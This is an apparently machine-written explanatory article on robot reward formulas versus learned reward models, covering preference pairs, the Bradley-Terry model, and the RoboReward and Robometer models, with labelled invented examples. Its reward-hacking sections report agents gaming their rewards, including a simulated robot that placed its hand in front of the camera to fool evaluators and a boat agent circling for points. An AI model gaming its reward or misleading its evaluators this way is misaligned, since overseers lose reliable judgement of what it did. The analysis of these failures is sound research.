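# Learned reward models and hand-written reward formulas in robotics: what the model captures and when a policy may be trained on it

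## Reward formulas, reward models and physical measurements

In robotics, a reward is a number that a training program computes from a robot's behaviour, and reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's controller to increase this number. Engineers usually write the reward by hand, as a formula over quantities that a simulator can measure, such as how far a limb strays from its target or how abruptly the motor commands change. They can instead show people pairs of recordings, ask which one is better, train a network to predict the answers, and use the network's output as the reward. This method became practical for complex simulated robots in 2017.

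A reward formula leaves out whatever its designer did not think of or could not express. A reward model, a network trained on human judgements, can supply some of what is missing. But it only approximates those judgements, and training a robot on it tends to push the robot towards behaviours where the approximation is poor. Engineers therefore have to decide when the model is good enough to train on, and what to measure afterwards.

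### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions from what it observes. A typical policy for a humanoid takes in joint angles, velocities and the tilt of the torso, and outputs a target position for every joint 50 times a second. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy from start to finish. Reinforcement learning runs the policy many times, usually in simulation, scores every step with the reward, and changes the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. It maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

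Training a robot in simulation can produce too much behaviour for people to grade by eye, so the reward has to be automatic, whether a person writes it or a network learns it. In *VICAR*, Kalaria, Zhang and Sastry (2026) trained a humanoid to serve table-tennis balls, pick up objects and climb a ladder. They ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, with 24 control steps per robot between updates and up to 30,000 updates. A full run is almost 3 billion steps, or nearly two years of robot time at 50 steps a second.

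### What a reward formula contains

The VICAR policies copy a recorded motion. Software extracts a person's movement from video and adapts it to the proportions of the G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, and the reward measures at each step how closely the robot matches the result:

reward = Σ w · exp(−error²/σ²) − penalties

Each tracking term compares one aspect of the robot's motion with the recording. It equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows, and σ sets how quickly it falls. With σ at 0.3 metres, an error of 10 centimetres leaves 0.89 of the term, 30 centimetres leaves 0.37, and 60 centimetres leaves 0.02. The weight w sets how much the term counts. The full list from Kalaria and colleagues is short:

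| Term | Weight | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Torso position | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Torso orientation | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Positions of tracked body parts, relative to the torso | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Orientations of tracked body parts | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Linear velocities of tracked body parts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Angular velocities of tracked body parts | 1.0 | π |
| Penalty: change in action from one step to the next, squared | −0.1 | none |
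| Penalty: joints beyond their soft limits | −10.0 | none |
| Penalty: contact force above 1 newton on any part except feet and wrists | −0.1 | none |

A perfect step earns 5 points from the six tracking terms and loses nothing to penalties.

The designers choose all of these numbers rather than deriving them from physics. Kalaria and colleagues followed earlier work, including *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which describes σ as an error scale "determined empirically". *PHUMA* (2025), a paper on a humanoid motion dataset, lists the same four values of σ in its table of BeyondMimic's reward. For much the same task, another team's paper, *MimicAll* (2026), halves the weight on body velocities, sets σ for angular velocity to 2.5 and adds terms for the joints.

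How designers choose such numbers is better documented for self-driving cars than for humanoids. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had published driving papers. They described their process for eight publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the trained policy satisfied them. This procedure catches faults that the designer notices while watching the policy, but few others.

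### A walk with a sliding foot

Suppose a humanoid learns to walk with a reward formula like the one above. In one rollout, the left foot should stay still while it carries the robot's weight, but it slides across the floor at 0.25 metres a second for a fifth of a second and ends up 5 centimetres out of place, which anyone watching would notice.

The slide barely lowers the reward that the formula gives. Liao and colleagues average the squared errors over all tracked body parts before taking the exponential, and *MoViC* (2026), which tracks humanoid motion with similar terms, averages over 12 parts. With 12 parts and the values in the table, the slide lowers the position term by about 0.002 points at its worst moment and the velocity term by about 0.005. The total loss is 0.0075 points out of 5, or 0.15 per cent. The contact penalty adds nothing, because it exempts the feet.

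In a second rollout, both feet might stay planted while the right forearm trails its target by the same 5 centimetres, with the same error in speed. If everything else matches, the two rollouts receive the same reward, because the average weights foot and forearm errors equally. Slightly smoother motor commands, by about 0.05 units per joint on a robot with 29 joints, can reduce the action penalty enough to offset the reward lost to the slide. If skidding allows those smoother commands, training can reinforce it.

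Designers who know about the problem can add a term for it. The reward in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) includes penalties for foot slip and for foot contact forces. Extra penalties can hurt tracking, however, and Liao and colleagues used only three for that reason. A slip penalty also corrects only slipping, while observers object to jitter, late touch-downs and unsteady support as well. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanTracker* that observers reliably prefer clean contacts even between rollouts with similar pose errors. The sliding walk serves here as an example of any defect that people see at once but the formula in use does not penalize.

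### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

People find it hard to give a robot's walk an exact score, such as 3.7 points, but much easier to say which of two walks is better. A preference pair consists of two rollouts of the same task, or two clips from them, and a judgement of which is better. A reward model is a network that engineers fit to many such judgements so that it can score behaviour.

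To get from choices to scores, most work uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every rollout has a hidden score r and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, not the error scale in the tracking terms. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 per cent. A difference of 1.1 gives 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 75 per cent, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90 per cent. So if three in four viewers prefer the clean walk to the sliding one, the fitted scores should differ by about 1.1. The hand-written formula scores both walks equally, which is equivalent to predicting that 50 per cent of viewers would prefer the clean walk.

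Fitting the network means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, but people judge whole clips, so a clip's score is usually the sum of the network's outputs over its steps. The network must learn from many comparisons which moments determined people's choices.

Preference comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Scores of 3.1 and 2.0 predict the same choices as 103.1 and 102.0, so no number of preference pairs can distinguish them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this as a limit on what is statistically identifiable. A score of 3.1 therefore does not mean "good", and a rule such as "accept any policy above 3" has no basis until someone ties the scale to known behaviour. The arbitrary constant can also harm training. If an episode ends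 as soon as the robot falls, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes how a fall affects the total. A large positive constant favours staying upright however badly the robot moves, while a large negative one favours falling early.

### The 2017 experiments

Researchers had trained agents from human ratings and rankings for years, mostly on much simpler problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, extended this approach to deep networks and simulated robots. While the policy practised against the current reward model, people compared clips of one to two seconds from that practice, and the team refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. Because comparisons leave the reward's additive constant arbitrary, the team normalised the model's output to an average of zero before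 training the policy on it. They also changed the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent however large the gap in score.

Their first test used eight standard simulated robotics tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the policy. With 700 human comparisons per task, the trained policies nearly matched policies trained on the real reward. When a program made the comparisons using the real reward, 1,400 of them gave slightly better results than training on the real reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave the policy credit earlier. Human comparisons were 50% to 100% as efficient as the program's. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, so small differences between the curves mean little.

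OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, a task with no existing reward function. After 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour, the policy could flip, land upright and do it again. For comparison, the team spent two hours writing a reward formula. The published formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height (weight 0.3), backward travel (0.05) and how hard the joints drive in the direction they are already moving (0.1). It has no term for landing. The robot trained on it did flip, but OpenAI judged the result much less elegant than the one from human feedback.

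The backflip experiment is good evidence that comparisons can be quicker than writing a formula when the goal is easy to recognise but hard to specify. It is only weak evidence that the learned reward was better in any wider sense, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and "elegant" was their own judgement of two animations.

The original task rewards penalised large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties, as the paper's appendix explains, because a person watching a video cannot see torque. This does no harm in simulation, but on hardware high torque heats motors and wears gears. A reward model fitted to judgements of video can capture little about torque except where the movement looks strained.

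### Reward hacking and embodied metrics

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the reward but fails at what the designers wanted the reward to measure. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be holding the object, but the evaluators approved. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

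When people misjudge a robot's behaviour, the reward model may still have predicted their answers accurately. In other cases, people would judge correctly but the model predicts their answers wrongly. Liu points out in *Reward Learning*, a set of course notes, that a learned reward that looks accurate on a validation set can still fail in this second way, because the policy searches for whatever maximises it. Continuing to train after a rising reward stops meaning better behaviour is called overoptimisation.

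An embodied metric is a measurement of what the robot's body and the objects around it physically did, such as falls, contact force, power drawn or distance slid. It provides a check that does not depend on anyone's impression of a video. For the walking humanoid, the obvious metric is how far each foot slides along the floor while bearing weight. The skid described above measures 5 centimetres, whatever reward the rollout received.

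### Three questions about one walk

An engineer who wants to replace or supplement the walking formula with a reward model needs to answer three questions, each requiring its own evidence.

Held-out preference pairs, including pairs like the clean walk and the sliding one, can test whether the model captures the judgement that the formula misses. The policies that produced those rollouts were never trained on the model, so a good result shows only that the model predicts preferences well for behaviour similar to what it was fitted on.

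A reward model that is accurate on the pairs of gaits viewers compared may be wrong about new gaits that a policy discovers while training on it. For example, the policy may discover a shuffle in which the feet hardly leave the floor. If the model scores the shuffle above a normal stride and people would not, training rewards the policy for shuffling, even if the model was accurate on the earlier pairs.

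Even a policy that people like on video may make the robot behave unacceptably, for example by landing too hard or running its motors hot, and simulation may make the policy look better than it is. Kalaria and colleagues' policy for lifting a box with both hands succeeded in every simulated trial but in 6 of 10 attempts on the real robot. Their ladder-climbing policy succeeded in 95.5 per cent of simulated trials but stumbled on hardware, although the motion it was copying was smooth. Neither result shows that the reward was the cause, but no score from the training run would have revealed the stumble.

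If the engineer penalises foot sliding in the reward, a low sliding distance after training confirms only that the policy optimised the penalty. Judging whether the walk is good requires another measurement, such as impact force at touch-down.

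## Finding what the reward formula leaves out

Comparing a reward formula with people's judgements of existing rollouts takes much less compute than adjusting the formula by trial and error, because it requires no new training. The comparison also helps an engineer decide whether adding one more term to the formula would be enough or whether to consider a reward model.

### Formulas that misled their designers

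OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players want to finish first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. OpenAI had assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. DeepMind (2020) blames this kind of behaviour on the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did maximise the score.

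The makers of CoastRunners did not design its score as a training reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a far simpler task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

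Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted reward values that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant considered avoiding thirst more important than avoiding hunger, and gave 0.3 points for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. Under that reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83 per cent) chose their values by ranking how good each situation was, although the algorithm maximises total reward over time.

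Watching the trained agents did not reliably correct these choices. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Of these, 15 had tried but not submitted a version that did much better with one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues also trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the results. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). These results come from one toy task, but they are a good reason to test a formula separately from any single training run.

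### Comparing the formula with people's judgements

The engineer starts by listing the formula's terms and noting what each one measures, which parts of the body it covers, its weight and the recorded quantity it is computed from. For the walking formula in the previous section, this list already shows that no term penalises a foot for moving while it bears weight.

The pairs of rollouts should come from several policies, since one policy tends to produce similar rollouts. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, collected 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, using agents they had trained on different rewards. Including the strongest policies available makes sense because a formula that looks fine on rollouts from weak policies can fail on those from stronger ones. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022)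 reports that more capable agents often score higher on a flawed reward while doing worse at the real task, sometimes with a sudden drop past a certain level of capability.

Both rollouts in a pair should also have the same length and starting position. Many formulas include a bonus for progress, such as getting closer to a goal, and this bonus alone can change which rollout scores higher if the starting positions differ.

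People then judge each pair without seeing the scores or knowing which policy produced which clip. Ideally, at least three people judge every pair, with the option to say they notice no difference, and briefly write down what bothered them. In the Lunar Lander study, a single expert, who was also an author, made all the judgements. Using one judge makes the answers more consistent but doesn't show whether other people would agree.

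The agreement rate is the share of pairs that the formula orders as people did, and tossing a coin would give about 50 per cent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a related measure that also handles ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the formula and the person order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the formula, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties, it equals twice the agreement rate minus 1, so an agreement rate of 71 per cent gives 0.42.

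Seeing even this single number seems to help designers. In the Lunar Lander study, 11 practitioners tuned the formula's eight weights to match the expert's judgements. All of them could see how their weights scored both clips in every pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six practitioners' final weights touched down on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

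Neither measure accounts for how serious a disagreement is. A formula that scores a fall above a clean walk has a worse fault than one that misorders ten pairs of nearly identical gaits, so the engineer should look at the pairs that viewers had strong opinions about before relying on the average.

### Why the formula and the viewers disagree

Once the engineer knows what viewers disliked in a rollout, a test from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* helps find the cause. The engineer edits the fault out of the recording, changes as little else as possible, and recomputes the score. For the sliding walk, the engineer holds the foot still in the recorded motion.

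If the score does not change, the formula has no term for the fault. For example, a driving formula that rewards progress but ignores passengers' comfort does not penalize hard acceleration or jerky steering. Similarly, the boat-race score did not directly reward progress around the course.

If the score improves but the edited rollout still scores lower than the one people liked less, a weight is probably wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine published driving formulas it examines give the crash a higher score. To check the weights, the engineer can keep the terms and have a program search for weights that reproduce people's judgements. If no weights do, the formula lacks something else.

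Comparing pairs of single rollouts does not reveal every wrong weight. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues give the example of a formula that awards 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The formula orders the three outcomes correctly, but a car that succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes earns 10p − 50(1 − p) on average, which is above zero whenever p exceeds 5/6. A car that crashes on one trip in seven therefore scores higher than one that stays parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applies this calculation to the nine published formulas. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score higher than a parked car.

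A fault can also be too brief to change the total reward much. In a ten-second rollout at 50 steps a second, a perfect robot earns 2,500 points under the walking formula. The foot slide lasts only 10 of the 500 steps and lowers that total by at most 0.003 per cent. Raising the weight on foot position until the slide matters would distort the rest of the walk, so a penalty on the worst moment, or on the number of slips, is a better remedy. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of automated systems that revise rewards using only summary statistics, because quite different failures can produce the same numbers.

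Sometimes the engineer cannot compute the new score because the recording does not contain the quantity that viewers reacted to. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a hypothetical robot whose reward depends on a program that recognises types of terrain. When the robot reaches lava, which is new to the program, the reward is arbitrary. In a more ordinary case, a robot carries a cup of coffee in a simulator that models the cup as a solid block, with no liquid to spill. A reward model that uses the same recorded quantities would have the same gap, so the engineer has to record more or give the model video.

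The remaining disagreements are between people. If two viewers prefer the longer stride and a third prefers the shorter one, no score can match all three. The engineer should set such pairs aside, including those where the formula's ranking matches the majority's.

### Adding a term or training a model

If engineers can name the missing quality and compute it, they should add a term for it to the formula. They can do this for foot sliding, because a simulator records both the foot's speed and the load on it. Other judgements depend on the whole motion, such as whether the arm swing fits the stride or whether a reach looks hesitant. Viewers may agree on these but be unable to state a rule that a program could apply at each step. In that case, a reward model is worth considering, either to replace the formula or to correct it.

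The standard formula for training a simulated cheetah to run rewards only forward speed, up to 10 metres a second. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on 100 preferences from people and another on preferences that a program derived from this formula. The agent trained on the formula's preferences often ran aggressively and sometimes rolled over, while the other moved more naturally. In one pair of clips, the cheetah stood still in one and lay back while moving forward in the other. The program chose the clip with forward movement, which people would normally reject for a running task. Both agents learned through a reward model, so the experiment compares the sources of the judgements and does not by itself justify going straight to a learned model.

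This is weak evidence for reward models in general. The authors supplied the human preferences themselves and did not report how often either agent rolled over. Adding a posture term to the cheetah's unusually simple formula might also have solved much of the problem, and it would have been the obvious thing to try first. In the same collection of benchmark tasks, the formula for a walking robot already rewards an upright torso as well as speed.

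Formulas have practical advantages too. An engineer can read every line, see which term raised the score and change that term without collecting new judgements. A formula also runs quickly in thousands of parallel simulations, where a large reward model can take a lot of compute.

Language models can now do much of the work of writing reward formulas as well. Eureka (2023) has a language model propose several formulas as code, trains a policy on each and keeps the best. The language model then revises the code using statistics from training. According to Lee and colleagues, such systems match or beat expert-written rewards on standard tasks, but Eureka never checks how the robot's behavior looks. When they asked Eureka for a humanoid that walks up to a package, keeps contact with it and pushes it to a target, the resulting policy threw the package.

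Their own system, the Reward Design Agent, adds a vision-language model, which reads both images and text. The system splits the instruction into steps, writes candidate formulas, trains policies on them, examines the rollouts and notes which steps went wrong. In the package task, one policy made the robot lean its torso against the box. The system reported weak hand contact and found that the reward for forward motion had outweighed the reward for contact. It then revised the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so the policy earned nothing for forward motion unless both hands were touching the box.

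On four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for following the instruction, against 0.47 for Eureka, but its policies completed the task less often (0.42 against 0.52). On 12 tabletop tasks, the Reward Design Agent led on both measures by smaller margins, scoring 0.95 against 0.87 for following the instruction and 0.90 against 0.87 for completing the task. The benchmarks' hand-written formulas did worse than both systems on every measure.

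However, GPT-4.1 gave the scores for following instructions, and no people rated the videos. The Reward Design Agent used GPT-5 to choose among its formulas, so part of its lead may reflect similar judgements by the two OpenAI models. The method also takes a lot of compute, since five rounds of eight candidates require 40 training runs for one humanoid task. Still, it shows that an automated judge can help find a missing term while the reward remains code that an engineer can read.

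### An example with 200 invented pairs

In an invented example, an engineer samples 200 pairs of walking rollouts from five policies and asks three viewers which rollout in each pair is better. The formula agrees with the majority on 142 pairs, or 71 per cent. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, but the real uncertainty is larger because rollouts from the same five policies resemble one another.

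The viewers split two to one on 24 pairs. The formula matched the majority on 13 of these and missed it on 11. Setting aside all 24 leaves 176 unanimous pairs, of which the formula orders 129 correctly, or 73 per cent. Removing only the 11 misses would have raised the rate to 75 per cent and made the formula look better than it is. The engineer then sorts the remaining 47 disagreements:

| Cause | Invented example | Pairs | Remedy |
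|---|---|---|---|
| Missing term that a program can compute | Foot slides while bearing weight | 22 | Add a slip penalty |
| Wrong weight | Smooth motor commands outweigh a swaying torso | 8 | Adjust the weights |
| Fault averaged away | One stumble in ten seconds | 7 | Penalise the worst moment |
| Missing quality with no known formula | Arm swing does not fit the stride | 6 | Consider a reward model |
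| Quantity not recorded | Foot lands on the edge of a mat missing from the log | 4 | Record it, or use video |

Changes to the formula could fix the disagreements in the first three rows, which make up 37 of the 47. If all the changes worked and did no harm elsewhere, the formula would order 166 of the 176 pairs correctly, or 94 per cent. A reward model might help with the other 10, but collecting thousands of judgements for them would be hard to justify before trying three edits. The engineer should check the edited formula on fresh pairs, because a new penalty can reverse pairs that the old formula ordered correctly.

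If the counts in the first and fourth rows were swapped, so that 22 disagreements concerned the arm swing and only 6 the sliding foot, the same edits would reach at most 85 per cent. Most of the remaining disagreements would concern a quality that viewers recognise but nobody can write down, which would make the case for training a reward model much stronger.

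## Collecting judgements and building the reward model

An engineer building a model that scores something like arm swing has to decide what to ask people, what data to give the model, whether to train it for one task or start from a general model, and how to combine its score with the existing formula. Each decision affects the mistakes the model is likely to make.

### Comparisons, scores and progress labels

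The simplest question to ask an annotator is which of two rollouts is better overall, but the answer is hard to interpret when the rollouts differ in several ways. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that moves toast onto a plate. In one rollout the arm picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast. Careful viewers may disagree about which rollout is worse, and an overall judgement does not record which fault decided it.

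Numerical scores do not require pairs, and a score can have a fixed meaning if someone writes it down. Without a definition, one person's 3 may be another's 4. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, define five levels of progress by the state at the end of a rollout:

| Score | State at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change towards the goal |
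| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Policies also seem to learn faster from a reward model that predicts progress than from one that predicts only success or failure. On three simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues fitted reward models to the simulator's record of success, of progress on a continuous scale, and of progress in five levels, then trained policies on each. The policies learned much more slowly from the success model than from either progress model. The two progress models worked about equally well, and the team chose five levels because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale.

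Progress labels, however, are a poor fit for the arm-swing problem. Two humanoids that reach the end of the room both get a 5, even if one swings its arms stiffly. These labels are much more useful when a formula cannot measure whether the robot finished the task than when viewers object to how it moved.

### Comparisons on named qualities

Freeform Preference Learning, the method from Torne and colleagues, splits the overall question into several. Annotators watch two full rollouts side by side and pick the better one separately for speed, smoothness, damage and so on. They can also mark two rollouts as equal on a quality, in which case the team drops that label. The reward model r takes the name of the quality, q, as an extra input:

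P(A better than B on q) = σ(r(A, q) − r(B, q))

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied once per quality, and training sums the errors over all the qualities judged for a pair. The network is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that takes the quality's name as ordinary text. Annotators who write "fast" or "speed" therefore contribute to much the same score, whereas a separate network for each label would split their answers.

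The team then trains the policy by imitation. It scores every recorded rollout on each quality, converts the scores to standard deviations above or below the average, and trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions given those numbers. A clumsy rollout might score −0.8 for smoothness and −2.1 for hygiene. To run the robot, an operator enters high numbers, and the policy produces the behaviour it has learned to match to them. The team can then record new rollouts, collect new judgements and repeat the process.

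Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, with 20 rollouts per task. The table compares its success rates with those of two alternatives. One trained the policy the same way but used a single overall preference per pair, and the other imitated the demonstrations and successful rollouts.

| Task | Named qualities | Overall preference | Imitation with successes |
|---|---|---|---|
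| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The overall-preference version received roughly as many labels as the other, except for the shorts, where matching the number would have cost too much. The average gain over the better alternative is 38 percentage points. The cube task inflates it somewhat, because with three bowls, a policy that cannot take a request would choose correctly about a third of the time. Without that task, the gap is still large, with averages of 73 and 40 per cent. In a simulated task of sorting two objects into containers, though, the method succeeded 84 per cent of the time against 79 per cent for overall preferences with equal numbers of labels, a difference within the margin of error.

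Labelling a pair of videos on several named qualities takes less time per label but more time per pair than giving a single overall preference. For the toast, annotators made 1,477 comparisons across 295 pairs under 41 different names, or five labels per pair. They gave each label about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference, since they had to watch the videos only once. A pair with five labels therefore took about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall preference.

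The team chose the qualities in advance for three of the four real tasks, so most of the evidence supports asking annotators about separate qualities rather than letting them invent their own. But annotators did notice different things as the robot improved. When judging the folded shorts, they first looked at whether each fold happened at all, and later at wrinkles and alignment. An engineer who fixes the list of questions at the start may miss faults that become visible only once the obvious ones are gone.

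Separate questions also let the engineer ask viewers only about the walking humanoid's arm swing, since a slip penalty can deal with the feet.

### Logged states or video

A reward model can take as input the quantities that a simulator logs, such as joint angles and contact forces, or the video that people watched. The network can be small if it uses logged quantities. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with a single hidden layer, whose inputs include the distances to the goal and the nearest obstacle. Scoring every step of the 4,096 parallel robots described earlier would take 204,800 evaluations per simulated second, which would require far less compute with a small network.

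A language model can also compare logs in place of human judges. *MAPL* (2026) gives a language model six consecutive states from each of two rollouts of Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot and asks which is better. It uses separate prompts for qualities such as stability and smoothness, and the smoothness prompt includes a count of foot slips and scrapes. One request covers 20 pairs, so labelling takes few requests. The labels come from the language model, however, so the engineer still needs some human judgements to check whether people agree with them.

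A model that takes logs as input misses whatever the logs omit, and it can also learn from data that viewers never saw. If the better-looking walks in the training pairs happened to use less torque, the model may learn to reward low torque, and a policy could then earn a high score by barely moving.

Video has different weaknesses. The camera may not show the contact between foot and floor, and the model usually receives only a few frames. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives its model eight frames of each video when it compares two. Eight frames spread evenly over a ten-second video are about 1.4 seconds apart, so a foot slide that lasts a fifth of a second would fall between frames six times out of seven. Torne and colleagues shrink each image to 128 by 128 pixels. If the image covers 2.5 metres of floor, a 5-centimetre slide moves the foot by less than three pixels.

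The choice of input depends on which data show the fault. Joint angles describe the arm swing completely, so a small network that reads logs should be enough to judge it. Detecting spilled liquid or a torn piece of toast requires video.

### RoboReward

Freeform Preference Learning trains on one task's judgements, so every new task requires collecting new ones. General reward models, which take a video and a written instruction, are meant to avoid this by working on robots and tasks they were not trained on.

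Most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues had to create examples of failure for RoboReward. They started from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of real robot, and altered the demonstrations in two ways.

For some examples, the team kept the video and changed the instruction. In one video, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. A language model might pair it with "place pepper in the shelf", which earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, or with "clean the pot on the stove", which earns a 1 on the five-level scale. For others, the team kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway. A vision-language model then checked each new example against the scale, and the team discarded those that failed.

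They also added RoboArena, a set of policy evaluations on real robots in which people had already scored both successes and genuine failures from 0 to 100. The full training set has 45,072 examples.

The test set has 2,831 examples, with task descriptions that do not appear in training. A person checked every label against the video, and the team removed any example that failed. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it may also have removed borderline cases where a reward model is most likely to go wrong. Lee and colleagues' RoboReward model with 8 billion parameters differed from the correct score by an average of 0.67 of a level, compared with 0.89 for the same network before this training and 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the other models they tested. On videos from one two-armed robot, the RoboReward model was off by 1.39 levels, so the overall average may not apply to a new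 robot.

Much of the accuracy comes from the manufactured failures. Without them, the error of a smaller version with 4 billion parameters rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But they made almost no difference on the genuine rollouts from RoboArena (0.81 with them, 0.80 without). A competent arm given the wrong instruction looks little like an arm that fumbles, and the results suggest that learning to recognise one barely helps with the other.

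Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks and compared it with a person who rewarded each success by hand. They tested every policy 20 times:

| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Google DeepMind built the model in the last row for reasoning about robots. RoboReward clearly improved both policies without anyone labelling the new tasks. The remaining gap to the human rewards is uncertain, since it amounts to five successes out of 20 on the first task and two on the second.

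### Robometer

RoboReward gives one score at the end of a rollout, while Robometer gives one at every frame. Liang and colleagues trained it on about a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts. Its training combines three objectives:

- **Progress.** In a successful demonstration with T frames, the model should output t/T at frame t, so progress rises steadily from near 0 to 1.
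- **Success.** The model should recognise the frame at which the robot has completed the task.
- **Preference.** Given two videos and an instruction, the model should pick the one that carries out the instruction better.

The progress objective is crude, because t/T keeps rising while a demonstrator pauses or corrects a mistake. It also gives no target for a failed attempt, where the robot may get close and then drop the object. Comparisons let the team use failed attempts too, because they only require knowing that a failure is worse than a success.

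Software makes these comparisons without human judges. It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or a video that matches the instruction with one that shows a different task. It also plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and marks the original as better. Each video supplies the same number of frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

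The comparisons helped the model distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Liang and colleagues measured how well its scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the correct order. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. The larger RoboReward model scored 0.47 on the same videos. The comparisons hardly changed how well the scores tracked progress through successful videos, so a test using only successes would have missed the improvement.

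The difference also appeared on a robot, where Liang and colleagues started from a policy that succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts at a simple task. Training with Robometer raised this to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Liang and colleagues built Robometer themselves, and their comparison covers few tasks.

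Neither system was built to score how gracefully a robot moves. Robometer's "preferences" mostly record which video shows more of the task completed, and both datasets concentrate on manipulation. Either model might detect that the walking humanoid had crossed the room, but neither was trained to reward a natural arm swing.

Engineers can adapt a general model with examples from their own task. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, and its ranking score on that dataset rose from 0.44 to about 0.80. The underlying vision-language model, which had not been trained on Robometer's earlier data, reached only 0.10 after the same training. Both kinds of recording concern whether the robot did the task, so the result does not show that a few hundred judgements of arm swing would be enough to adapt the model.

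### Replacing the formula or adding to it

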